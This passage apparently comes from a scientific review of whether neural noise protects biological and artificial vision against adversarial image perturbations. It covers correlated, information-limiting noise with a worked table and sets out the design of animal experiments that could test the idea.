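Neural responses generally vary less in the sensory periphery than in the cortex, whereas artificial networks gain most from noise in their first layers. This difference may count against the idea that noise protects biological vision. Preble and colleagues raise this objection to their own results and suggest that a whole network may correspond to the cortex, with the periphery as its input. The first noisy layer would then be an early cortical area.

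This reply fits VOneNet, which adds noise after the V1 filters. It fits the EVNets of Piper and colleagues less well, because they were more robust when some of the noise was added at the retinal stage than when all of it was added after the VOneBlock.

The difference in variability may also be smaller than the objection implies. *Spatial Attention Weakly Modulates Visual Responses in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* reports that the variance of spike counts in this relay between retina and cortex was 0.92 to 0.95 times the mean, slightly below the Poisson value of 1. *Thalamus exhibits less sensory variability quenching than cortex* found lower variability in the lateral geniculate nucleus than in V4, but the difference was not statistically significant.

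### Noise that neurons share

The VOneBlock's noise is independent across units, so later layers can average much of it away. Neurons in the cortex, however, share some of their fluctuations, and averaging cannot remove the shared part.

In the earlier example, an attack raises each unit's response by 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the resulting shift in the summed response, in standard deviations of the summed noise.

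| Number of units | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.1 between units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.79 |

With shared noise, the shift never exceeds 0.79 standard deviations, no matter how many units there are. By the earlier bound for Gaussian noise, such a shift can change the probability of any answer by at most 0.31.

The shared noise equally hides a real change in the image that shifts the units in the same way. It also doesn't protect against attacks that shift the units in other directions. If an attack raises half of the 100 units and lowers the other half, the shared noise cancels when the later layers subtract one half from the other, and the shift is 2.6 standard deviations.

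Neuroscientists call noise shared between neurons "information-limiting" when it looks exactly like a change in the stimulus. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that the cortex should have such noise because it receives its input from a smaller population of neurons and inherits their noise along with the signal. Adding more cortical neurons cannot separate that noise from the signal.

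*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* found that, in recordings from mouse V1, shared noise made information about a stimulus's direction of movement grow more slowly than the number of neurons. The study predicts that tens of thousands of neurons hold 95 per cent of this information, far fewer than V1 contains. *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold* also found information-limiting noise in a model of the retina.

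The low level of noise in the retina may be less puzzling given that the cortex inherits it. A small fluctuation in the retina reaches many cortical neurons at once, so it could hide a perturbation better than its size suggests. The same effect may have helped the EVNets, because units in their V1 stage share the noise from the retinal stage. However, that comparison was not designed to test shared noise, and misleading gradients could also have weakened the attack more.

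### What an animal experiment would have to vary

A direct test would change the variability of V1 neurons without changing their average responses, then measure how adversarial perturbations affect later areas and behaviour. Changing one without the other is difficult. In Carandini's account, much of the variability arises because small fluctuations push a cell over its firing threshold, so moving the cell closer to the threshold also changes its average response.

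Natural changes in variability are also confounded by changes in the average response. *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits* reports that variability in macaque V1 depends on stimulus size and cortical layer, but changing the stimulus also changes the average response. In mice, *Locomotion modulates specific functional cell types in the mouse visual thalamus* found slightly lower variability in V1 during running, along with stronger responses. Experimenters could select trials with matching average responses, or find a way to add fluctuations without changing the average.

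Experiments would also need to vary the size of the perturbation and the amount of noise shared between neurons. If noise hides perturbations, reducing the noise should make small perturbations easier to detect from single trials and more harmful to recognition, with little effect on large ones. Averaging over repeated trials, as Guo and colleagues did to measure sensitivity, would remove the noise being studied.

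A short experiment of this kind could not test whether noise helps the brain learn more robust features, because an adult animal might keep most of that benefit after its neurons became less variable, as a VOneNet does when its noise is switched off after training. A test would have to change the variability while the animal learns to recognise new objects, then compare its robustness with that of other animals, all tested at the same level of noise.
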